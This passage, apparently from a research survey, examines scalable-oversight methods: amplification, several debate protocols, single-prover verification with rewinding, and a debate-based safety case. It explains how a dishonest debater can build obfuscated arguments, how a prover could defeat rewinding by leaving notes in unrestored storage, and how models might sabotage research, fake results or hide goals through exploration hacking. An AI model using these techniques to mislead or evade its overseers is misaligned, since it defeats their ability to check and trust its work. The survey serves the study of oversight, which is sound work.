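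The model then learns to predict the answers that the person and copies of the model produce together, a step called distillation. The improved model replaces the old one, and the process repeats. At first the model is useless and the person answers only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it learns next. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree of questions behind an answer, but the trained model answers without building the tree.

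Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 32 shuffles, the model can ask where it is after 16, and then where 16 more would take it. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A fixed program did the splitting, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split real problems usefully.

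If training were perfect and went on forever, the model would answer every question exactly as the person would with the model's help. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is equivalent to an infinite tree of copies of one person, in which each copy can pass subquestions to others.

### What is proved about the tree

The theorems about amplification concern this ideal tree. Irving and colleagues note that a tree of polynomial depth can settle the same PSPACE questions as debate. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that a tree of unlimited depth can settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time. If the copies can pass each other references to texts too long to read, the tree can solve any problem that a program can solve.

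In the exponential-time proof, the person simulates a computer one step at a time. When asked for the computer's state after step i, the person asks for its state after step i − 1 and the symbol it is reading, then works out the next step. Even if i is about 2¹⁰⁰, it takes only about 100 bits to write down, so every question stays short. But the tree of questions is then about 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, and a single wrong answer can make every later step wrong.

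Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about what such proofs mean for real systems. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems beyond polynomial time, so no trained system will match the ideal system in the proofs, and arguments about the ideal can't establish that the trained system is safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges with unlimited data is a reason to trust it more. This reply gives developers a reason to prefer methods that behave well in the ideal case, but no way to estimate how far a trained model will fall short of it.

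The claim that trained copies stay faithful to the person's judgment is a conjecture. In the shuffling task, Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always slightly less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The combined system was in turn slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level shallower. A model might also learn the right answers in training while pursuing another goal. The theorems about HCH cannot rule this out because they assume a perfect copy.

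Amplification also relies on the conjecture that enough questions can be split into subquestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists amplification among methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects more broadly that no single way of filling in the details makes the whole scheme work. Christiano's replies answer particular objections but, in the critic's view, make other difficulties worse.

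### How errors accumulate

If every question splits into three, a tree with ten levels of splitting has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, called leaves. If each leaf has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong answer, 59 are wrong on average, and the chance that all are right is 0.999⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. An average of many estimates can still be useful with this many errors, but a proof with 59 false steps is invalid. For a 99% chance that every leaf is right, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 6 million, and each extra level would divide this limit by three. Plain amplification therefore fails the test that the tolerated error should not shrink as the task grows.

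Von Neumann dealt with unreliable parts by running copies and taking a vote. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the inputs to a gate in such a circuit carry the same information, so they can correct each other, while the branches of an agent tree, such as an amplification tree, do different subtasks that all have to succeed.

Developers can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If errors are independent, a majority of three reduces the error rate at each leaf from 0.1% to 0.0003%, and the chance that all 59,049 leaves are right rises to 84%. With five answers per leaf, it is 99.94%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed per step in a chain of n steps grows only with the logarithm of n, if the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong one by at least a fixed margin. *Solving a Million-Step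 LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that this also works in practice on a suitable task. The method split the task into the smallest possible steps, corrected errors at each one, and discarded outputs whose form suggested a mistake.

These figures depend heavily on the copies making independent mistakes. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake they all share. If a tenth of the 0.1% error rate comes from shared mistakes, the chance that all the leaves are right is about 0.3% even with unlimited copies. Voting also raises the error rate on questions the model usually gets wrong, for example from 60% to 65% with a vote of three.

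*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares voting among copies of an agent with giving one agent more time to think. In its example, an agent fails 16% of the time, and would still fail 8% of the time however long it thought. If the copies share more than about half of their failures, a vote among many copies does worse than one long attempt. Shared failures can also hurt a vote among different agents. In a model with three such agents, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) attributes most of the vote's failures on harder tasks to the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the strongest.

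### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognized the problem of accumulating errors in 2016 and proposed "reliability amplification" as a remedy. He assumes that each agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approval.

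Suppose ε is 1%. The chance that two or three of the agents are adversarial is 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one is adversarial is 2.9%. If the aligned agents cannot recognize the bad proposal, it wins a third of the time and the error rate stays at about 1%. If they reject it nine times out of ten, the error rate falls to about 0.3%. If they always reject it, the error rate falls to 0.03%, as in von Neumann's vote.

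Perfect recognition would produce something very like a threshold. Suppose one round of amplification combines ten decisions, any of which can ruin the result, so that it multiplies a small error rate ε by about ten. A vote before each decision changes ε to roughly 3ε², so a full round changes it to about 30ε². The error rate therefore falls if ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. Starting from 1%, it would fall to 0.3% after one round and about 0.03% after two.

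If recognition succeeds nine times out of ten, there is no such threshold. Each vote multiplies a small error rate by about 0.3 and each round of amplification multiplies it by ten, so the error rate triples per round however small it was at first. Two rounds of voting for each round of amplification would reduce the overall factor to 0.9. But time spent arguing leaves agents less time to think about the task, so voting loses some of the capability that amplification gains. Christiano's proposal works only if the gain exceeds the loss. He considered this plausible but not certain, and he did not prove it or the existence of a threshold.

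Christiano also explained why the classical proof does not carry over. A circuit has one correct output, but a question may have many good answers. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers cannot agree on anything, no vote can reduce the error below 1%. In a long task, the agents may also have different plans, so choosing one agent's first step can make the group depend on that agent for the remaining steps. The agents must also be about equally capable, because a much cleverer adversary could find harmful proposals that the others would not recognize as harmful.

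Some later theorems cover parts of this problem. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* assumes a single correct answer at each step. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) allows several acceptable next steps and lets errors on one step depend on everything earlier. It requires that the proposals include a useful step and that a selector can tell better from worse slightly more often than chance. If the selector is right 55% of the time, about 2,800 repeated comparisons with independent errors reduce its error rate to one in a million. *Odds Law* (2026) presents its theorem as the problem-solving counterpart of the threshold theorem, with a verifier's accuracy replacing a part's error rate. It emphasizes that correlated errors limit the gain.

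None of these theorems establishes a threshold for Christiano's proposal, in which errors may come from an agent trying to mislead the others. His model also assumes that each agent's alignment is independent of the others'. But three copies of one trained model have the same weights, so if one has a hidden goal, all three do, and the chance of an adversarial majority is close to ε instead of 3ε².

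## Debate and interactive proofs with limited computing power

Under the 2018 debate theorem, an honest Bob beats a lying Alice because he always knows which part of her argument is false. Debaters with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kept happening when people tried debate.

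### Obfuscated arguments

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. At first, some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and devoted each round to one of them. Other debaters used a word in one sense and later insisted on another. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that has not seen how the debate continued. A vague debater then has to commit to a meaning or risk a contradiction. Because the debaters were human, a teammate played the copy.

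The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Spot checks barely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step of the false argument holds up too.

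Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement B that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, and replaces F with two claims:

1. B implies F.
2. If B implies F, then F.

Exactly one of these is false. If B is true, the first is false. If B is false, the second is false, and the first counts as true in formal logic. Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. Alice can then split both claims again, using new statements. A true claim always splits into two true ones, so there is still only one false claim. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and checking one at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one.

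Another of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime. A liar who denies this can claim that there is no factor below some number X and no factor above it. An opponent who always knew which half to attack could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might dismiss this argument, since searching for factors is plainly harder than proving that the test works. Nothing similar distinguished the false physics arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and most of their steps were necessary. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step for the honest side to win.

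The researchers built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments show that the strategy exists but not how often it would succeed.

This strategy breaks the 2018 guarantee. When Alice misstates the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob must know which half of the range she miscounted, and he may have no feasible way to count either. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out and a randomized algorithm to check in polynomial time. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the result looks just like a good answer.

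They thought people could still trust two kinds of argument. One is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw. The other is robust, meaning its conclusion is right unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols have built on both.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restricts debate to questions that a person could settle by following a complete written argument. Alice writes out all T steps of the argument, some of which are human judgments, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Bob goes through them and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. This is the same device as the cross-examination of the judge's circuit in the ideal case, but applied to Alice's whole argument.

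Alice cannot obfuscate because she writes out every step and Bob can check each one himself. An honest debater needs only about T log T operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments is constant regardless of T. The protocol also covers questions where Alice must first come up with a plan, as long as she can write a justification that a person could follow. Both debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately.

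People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a conclusion requires a yes to each of 1,000 questions. If the probability of a yes falls from 100% to 99.9% on every question, the probability of 1,000 yeses falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice could therefore change the result by misstating each probability by an amount too small to notice.

To prevent this, the theorem assumes a smoothness condition. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ, for some fixed K. At each question, Alice states the probability p that a person would answer yes. Copies of Alice and Bob then each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the debate uses yes as the answer if the fractional part of their sum is at most p. If either debater chooses at random, the other cannot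 steer the outcome.

If Bob thinks Alice's estimate p is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks many people that question. For example, Alice might exclude a study from a review of research on caffeine and learning because she expects three quarters of people to find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, Alice wins when the share of people who find the study clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins the debate with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability as high as needed.

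The number of human answers grows in proportion to K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in p. Much of that number comes from loose bounds in the proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million answers are enough to measure p that precisely with 99% confidence, but that is still far too many for one debate. A version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants. K can also be as large as T, and it nearly is when 1,000 answers must all be yes. The protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

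Its main limitation is that the complete argument has to exist. If a question splits into 99 parts, each of those into 99 more, and each of those into another 99, the judge checks only one of the 970,299 resulting parts, but the debaters must work through all of them.

### Asking for probabilities

Debate was attractive partly because the debaters could write out only a small portion of an enormous argument. Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, restores this advantage. The current version appears in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which part is false, and instead gives a probability for each combination of answers. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That part becomes the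 subject of the next round, and a human judgment settles the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses in proportion to it if she didn't.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives the claim a probability of zero and each part a probability of 90%. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

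But Bob could also use low probabilities to attack a sound argument. The protocol therefore requires a stable decomposition, a way of splitting the question so that small errors in the parts have little effect on the final answer. Formally, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. When ten parts must all be true, ρ is 10, because if each part is wrong 10% of the time and no two are wrong at once, some part is always wrong.

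Stability ensures that an honest Alice can find a part of Bob's argument to challenge. If ρ is 4 and Bob assigns a true conclusion a 40% chance of being false, he has to assign at least one part a 10% chance of being false, and Alice can challenge that part. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob finally contradicts himself, or a person contradicts him, an honest Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

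The theorem guarantees Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if she can answer every part correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable at all d levels. If she lies, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second bound does not require stability. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Bob can defeat them whether they are true or false.

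The guarantee is weaker than that of the 2023 protocol in two ways. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice could still lie successfully on a few of them. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first.

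Bob's work also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), because he must track every combination of answers. Suppose q is 10, ρ is 4 and d is 3, and Alice must be right at least 95% of the time. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound on Bob's work is about 6 × 10¹⁹ times the length of the question, although the full argument has only 1,000 parts at the bottom level. The protocol takes less work than writing out the full argument only when the argument is very deep and q is small.

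Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired an error in the first version of the main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probability of one part given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each part on its own.

### Checking a random part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, and she loses if he is right. If he does not object, he picks one part at random, and the debate continues with her answer to it. After d levels, a person judges the last part.

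Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion, and she lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding a paper that doesn't support the conclusion. With 16 random checks, he finds one more than 99% of the time. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single wrong listing is enough to reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

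| Papers Alice says support the conclusion | False ones needed to reverse the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The election auditor was in the same position, and needed only a small sample when the margin was wide.

The ρ in the last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which extends the idea of a margin to any rule for combining answers. A set of answers is sensitive if changing all of them would change the conclusion. Each answer i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. With 66 claimed supporters, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of them, so each can have a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If q parts must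 all be true, each part is a sensitive set by itself, so every weight must be 1 and ρ is q. The stability condition for prover-estimator debate uses the same ρ.

Bob also uses the weights to choose an answer, picking answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive set, since correcting them all would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Repeating this over d levels catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is now the highest sensitivity the protocol allows.

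Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice gains nothing by making them hard to check. He only has to understand how the answers combine. This is easy for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule with 99 yes-or-no inputs has to cover about 6 × 10²⁹ possible sets of answers. In general, either the number of inputs q must be small or the rule must be simple.

With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, each run of the protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie, and 293 runs give 99% confidence. Each run takes one human judgment, while checking the whole tree would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. If Alice instead claimed bare majorities at every level, ρ would be 50, ρᵈ would be 125,000, and 99% confidence would take about 576,000 runs, more than half the number of judgments needed to check the whole tree.

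The protocol needs a lot of computation to handle arguments built with the logical recipe for obfuscation. Each claim in such an argument splits into two parts that must both be true, so ρ and q are both 2. With twenty levels, ρᵈ is about a million, the same as the number of claims at the bottom. Sampling therefore gives Bob no advantage, though he can refuse to debate the argument or check a large share of it.

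Where the condition holds, the guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to every question rather than only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does, so Bob's method does not require knowing how Alice lies. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Alice must still be able to find a stable decomposition and answer all its parts.

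### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in the tree and all the questions at the bottom are different, such a protocol must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of those questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% confidence, the minimum is 63 questions, while the protocol described above uses 293. The ratio between the two grows only with the confidence required.

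The proof resembles the argument about two elections that differ in one ballot. For any checker that asks m questions, there is a sensitive set of bottom-level answers such that the checker looks at any of them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If people had answered those questions the other way, the correct conclusion would be different, but the checker would usually see the same thing. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob.

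The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, whose judge needs only one human judgment for the same tree. The bound also counts Bob's questions, including those he answers by predicting what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob may go through all 970,299 parts to find the one to show the judge.

To get past the bound, a protocol would need to drop one of the bound's assumptions. Li and colleagues suggest exploiting Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or using some knowledge of how human judgment works instead of only querying it. The proof of IP = PSPACE uses this kind of knowledge about ordinary computations. Li and colleagues consider the same approach implausible for human judgment, because it would amount to reading the code that produces the judgment, but a weaker assumption about human judgment might be enough.

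### One prover instead of two

A single AI system that proves its own answers would avoid debate's assumption that one of two equally capable systems is truthful. Cryptographers already have methods for proving that the result of an ordinary computation is correct. Such a proof is called succinct if checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation.

A random oracle is a black box that gives a fixed but random answer to each query. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for any time limit t, there are t-step computations querying a random oracle that no verifier can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the proof only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power. For some other kinds of oracle, that weaker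 security requirement does make succinct proofs possible.

Suppose a computation takes the answers to a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the result. A verifier who asks 10,000 of the questions has only a 1% chance of noticing that a randomly chosen answer has changed. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer to the changed question. Its messages are then the same ones an honest prover would have sent before the change, so the verifier almost always accepts a false result.

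In a related theorem, Barbara and colleagues show that when the prover must first find a solution, the proof may have to be about as long as the solution, even if the verifier can ask many more questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that with a random oracle, neither a single prover nor a debate can in general convince a verifier that a solution exists while keeping it hidden. It also constructs proofs that do this when the oracle signs its answers, so that anyone can confirm the answers came from the oracle.

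The impossibility theorem covers every computation and relies on an oracle with no structure. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, gets around it by restricting the class of computations and assuming that the oracle has structure.

The first is to require a robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and shows by ordinary methods that the result follows from the list. This part involves no black box, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. The verifier then checks a random sample of the listed answers by asking the oracle the same questions. If ε is 5%, a false result requires more than 5% of the listed answers to be wrong, and 90 random checks find a wrong one with 99% probability, however long the list is.

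The commitment is essential when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could otherwise change the list after learning which entries the verifier will check. One version uses cryptography for the commitment and lets the verifier work very quickly, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another is secure against any prover, but the verifier's work includes a term proportional to ε times the number of questions. For a fixed ε, this second version therefore reduces the number of human judgments but doesn't save much computation.

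The second way is to assume a structured oracle whose answers come from a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 in one variable agree at most at 1,000 points, so nobody can change one answer without changing almost all the others. One query at a random point is very likely to reveal a lie, even if the computation is not robust. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, so this method could verify work based on a fixed collection of documents. The method is much less suitable for human judgment, which has no values at the extra points a polynomial needs.

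### Rewinding the prover

A developer can restore an AI system to an earlier state so that it has no memory of what followed, which an ordinary verifier cannot do to an outside party. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of cryptographic commitments. The prover computes its list of answers and a record of the computation, and encodes both with an error-correcting code, but sends neither. The verifier asks for one symbol of the encoded text, restores the prover to the moment it finished the text, and asks for another. No reply can depend on the other questions, so the prover can do no better than if it had written everything down in advance. Cross-examination uses copies for the same purpose.

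The protocol works for robust computations and is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier reads the computation once, then makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. Its running time after that reading depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. Unlike cryptographic proofs, the protocol does not rely on unproven assumptions, which Guan and colleagues note are under increasing scrutiny because of AI.

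The verifier must control everything the prover can remember. The guarantee fails if the prover can leave notes in storage that the verifier does not restore. An AI agent with access to the internet or a shared file system would have many places to leave such notes.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the weak judge from the 2018 debate experiment, which classifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Their computation runs this judge on many random sets of six pixels from one image and takes a majority vote on a proposed digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, and its probability of accepting a false result was at most about 10⁻¹². With 67 million sets, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running it.

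These savings depend on robustness, so Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images for which the computation accepted the correct digit and would still do so with up to an eighth of the judge's answers wrong. In the tests, the computation could typically tolerate about 30% wrong answers. The experiment therefore measures the resources verification needs when the computation is robust, but does not test how often it is robust.

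### Instability as the common obstacle

*How to Avoid Debate* explains the impossibility theorem in terms of instability. If a result depends on every oracle answer being correct, a verifier has to check them all. The positive theorems assume that the result is less sensitive to wrong answers. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures this sensitivity. It is a million for the odd-or-even computation with a million questions and about 4 for the majority vote with two thirds in favor. For a single level, about 4.6ρ random checks are enough for 99% confidence, and fewer than 0.98ρ are never enough. An ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, so the single-prover protocols and the newest debate protocols rely on closely related conditions.

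This makes the stability assumption better motivated than most assumptions in possibility results. The lower bound shows that instability adds work for any method limited to asking questions. Still, the positive theorems exclude the cases that the impossibility theorem describes, and how many real questions remain after that exclusion is an empirical matter.

A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps is a difficult case because a single false step invalidates it, so ρ is 1,000. For ordinary computations, such a proof can be made stable. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker can learn something useful about its validity from only three randomly chosen bits. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for computations that include a black box, so it does not cover arguments that depend on human judgment.

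Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy instead, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but does not make a long argument stable in the sense their theorem requires. If nine people answer each of the 1,000 questions, changing five of the 9,000 answers is enough to reverse the conclusion. Each answer then needs a weight of 1/5, so ρ rises from 1,000 to 1,800. Random checks are less likely to catch a liar who can choose where to put five false answers among 9,000 than one who needs a single false answer among 1,000.

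## Whether any debate or amplification result is a feasibility proof

No theorem about debate or amplification yet meets the standard that the threshold theorem set for quantum computing. The closest is the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues. In it, Alice splits a claim into parts, and Bob picks one at random to examine unless her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. The protocol's guarantee covers every question, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that similar protocols cannot do much better, but it fully meets only one of the five tests for a feasibility proof.

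### The October 2026 protocol on the five tests

The result meets the requirement that the target be exact. The correct answer is the one that follows from people's judgments of the smallest parts, combined by a rule everyone accepts in advance, so nobody can redefine success after the debate. If people's judgments are wrong, that answer may still be false, which limits the guarantee's value, but the target remains exact.

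The assumptions should also concern parts and be measurable, and the protocol only partly meets this requirement. The sensitivity ρ of a particular argument is easier to determine than a gate's error rate, because Bob can calculate it exactly from Alice's stated answers before anyone knows whether they are true. But developers also need to know beforehand whether a question has a stable decomposition and whether Alice can find it. If she fails, it may be because her claim is false, because every sound argument for it is fragile, or because she missed a better argument.

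Developers could test an AI system on questions with known answers and count how often it finds a sound argument that passes Bob's check. That rate would be harder to extrapolate than a gate's error rate. A large quantum computer uses the same kinds of gates that engineers tested in a small one, but hard research questions may not break down the way familiar ones do. UK AISI lists the stability of real arguments as an open empirical problem and proposes testing, with both people and AI systems, how small changes affect the results.

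Another assumption is that the rule for combining answers gives the right conclusion whenever the answers to the parts are right. The rule therefore has to reject any split that leaves out something important. If Alice defends a drug with ten true statements about its benefits, someone has to notice that the side effects are missing. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule, and they allow the rule to reject sound splits that are hard to verify. Experiments are needed to measure how often people would overlook a gap.

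The kind of error determines whether the result passes the test that the tolerated error should not shrink as the task grows. The theorem assumes that the people who judge the smallest parts never err. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and three levels, 293 runs catch a liar with 99% confidence. If these people erred at random 0.1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of those runs about a quarter of the time. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer solves this. If each person is independently wrong 10% of the time, asking 33 people per question keeps the chance of a false accusation below 1%. With ten levels, 63 people are enough. The protocol can therefore tolerate a fixed rate of independent mistakes at any depth.

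Voting does not help with mistakes that people share. Suppose each claim has 99 parts and Alice says that 66 of them support it. She can defend a false claim by misstating 17 parts, then defend each of those by misstating 17 smaller parts, and so on. After three levels, she has given 17³ = 4,913 false answers to the 970,299 questions at the bottom of the tree. If most people would wrongly accept those answers, which cover only 0.5% of the questions, she never loses. A fourth level reduces this share to 0.09%. The protocol therefore fails the test for shared mistakes. A few well-placed faults can defeat a quantum code in the same way, but no adversary chooses where noise occurs.

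The overhead is modest only for shallow trees. The table shows how many runs are needed to catch a liar with 99% confidence when each claim has 99 parts. Each run ends with one question for a human judge.

| Levels | Questions at the bottom | Runs if ρ = 2 | Runs if ρ = 4 | Runs if ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 970,299 | 35 | 293 | 4,603 |
| 6 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 293 | 19,000 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4,700 | 4.8 million | 46 billion |

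With ρ at 4, a tree a million times larger takes about 64 times as many runs. This is far less work than checking every part, but it grows faster than the threshold theorem's overhead, which grows only as a power of a logarithm. At five minutes per judgment, settling one question with ten levels would take about 400,000 hours of human work.

Li and colleagues assume that the depth d grows with the logarithm of the question's length n, which keeps ρᵈ below some fixed power of n. An argument in which each step builds on the last can be much deeper. At a depth of 100, ρ = 2 would require about 6 × 10³⁰ runs, and even ρ = 1.1 would require about 63,000. Better codes later reduced the enormous overhead of the first quantum codes. The lower bound limits similar progress here, because a protocol that treats human judgment as a black box cannot avoid the factor ρᵈ.

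The last test requires an explicit construction, and the theorem provides one for Bob but not for Alice. Bob finds ρ and the probabilities for his random choice by solving a linear program. For Alice, the theorem shows only that she wins if she can find a suitable split and answer its parts. The threshold theorem, by contrast, gives a way to convert any ideal circuit into a reliable one. An equivalent for debate would convert fragile arguments into stable ones, and UK AISI lists such "stability threshold theorems" for natural language among its open problems.

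### Amplification on the same tests

Amplification does worse overall, although its overhead may be lower.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | Met in theory | The target is the answer a person would give with unlimited copies to consult, but whether this answer is right is a separate conjecture |
| Measurable assumptions | Partly met | Developers can compare the model with the combined system it imitates, but cannot tell in advance whether a question will split usefully |
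| Tolerated error does not shrink | Not met | If each question splits into three, each extra level divides the tolerated error by three |
| Modest overhead | Met in small experiments | Training used about twice the usual computation per question, but no theorem covers real tasks |
| Explicit construction | Partly met | The training loop is explicit, but the way a person would split real questions is not |

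The failure on error tolerance is the most serious. Christiano's voting scheme would fix it if agents almost always recognized bad proposals, but nobody has proved that they would. Amplification also has no counterpart to Bob's sensitivity check, so a fragile tree of answers can look the same as a robust one.

### From a theorem to a trained system

A protocol theorem describes what happens when AI systems play well. Developers also need to know that training will produce systems that play well and keep doing so. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the missing steps. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data center. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends out a report,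 and then developers reset the data center. The paper mainly examines the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At this equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
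4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The October theorem strengthens the case for the first claim, because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the incentive may be weak, because a liar may lose only one debate in ρᵈ, which is about one in a million for ρ = 4 and ten levels. A penalty that rare would have little effect on training unless it were very large.

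Training may also fail to find the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training would find it, from games simple enough to write out as a table. They also worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. They consider the lack of a robust guarantee against this a major gap.

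Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how debaters learn. Their debaters do not know how the judge decides, and see only the verdicts, not the correct answers. For some problems, debaters who compete cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition may therefore not lead debaters to a winning strategy even if one exists.

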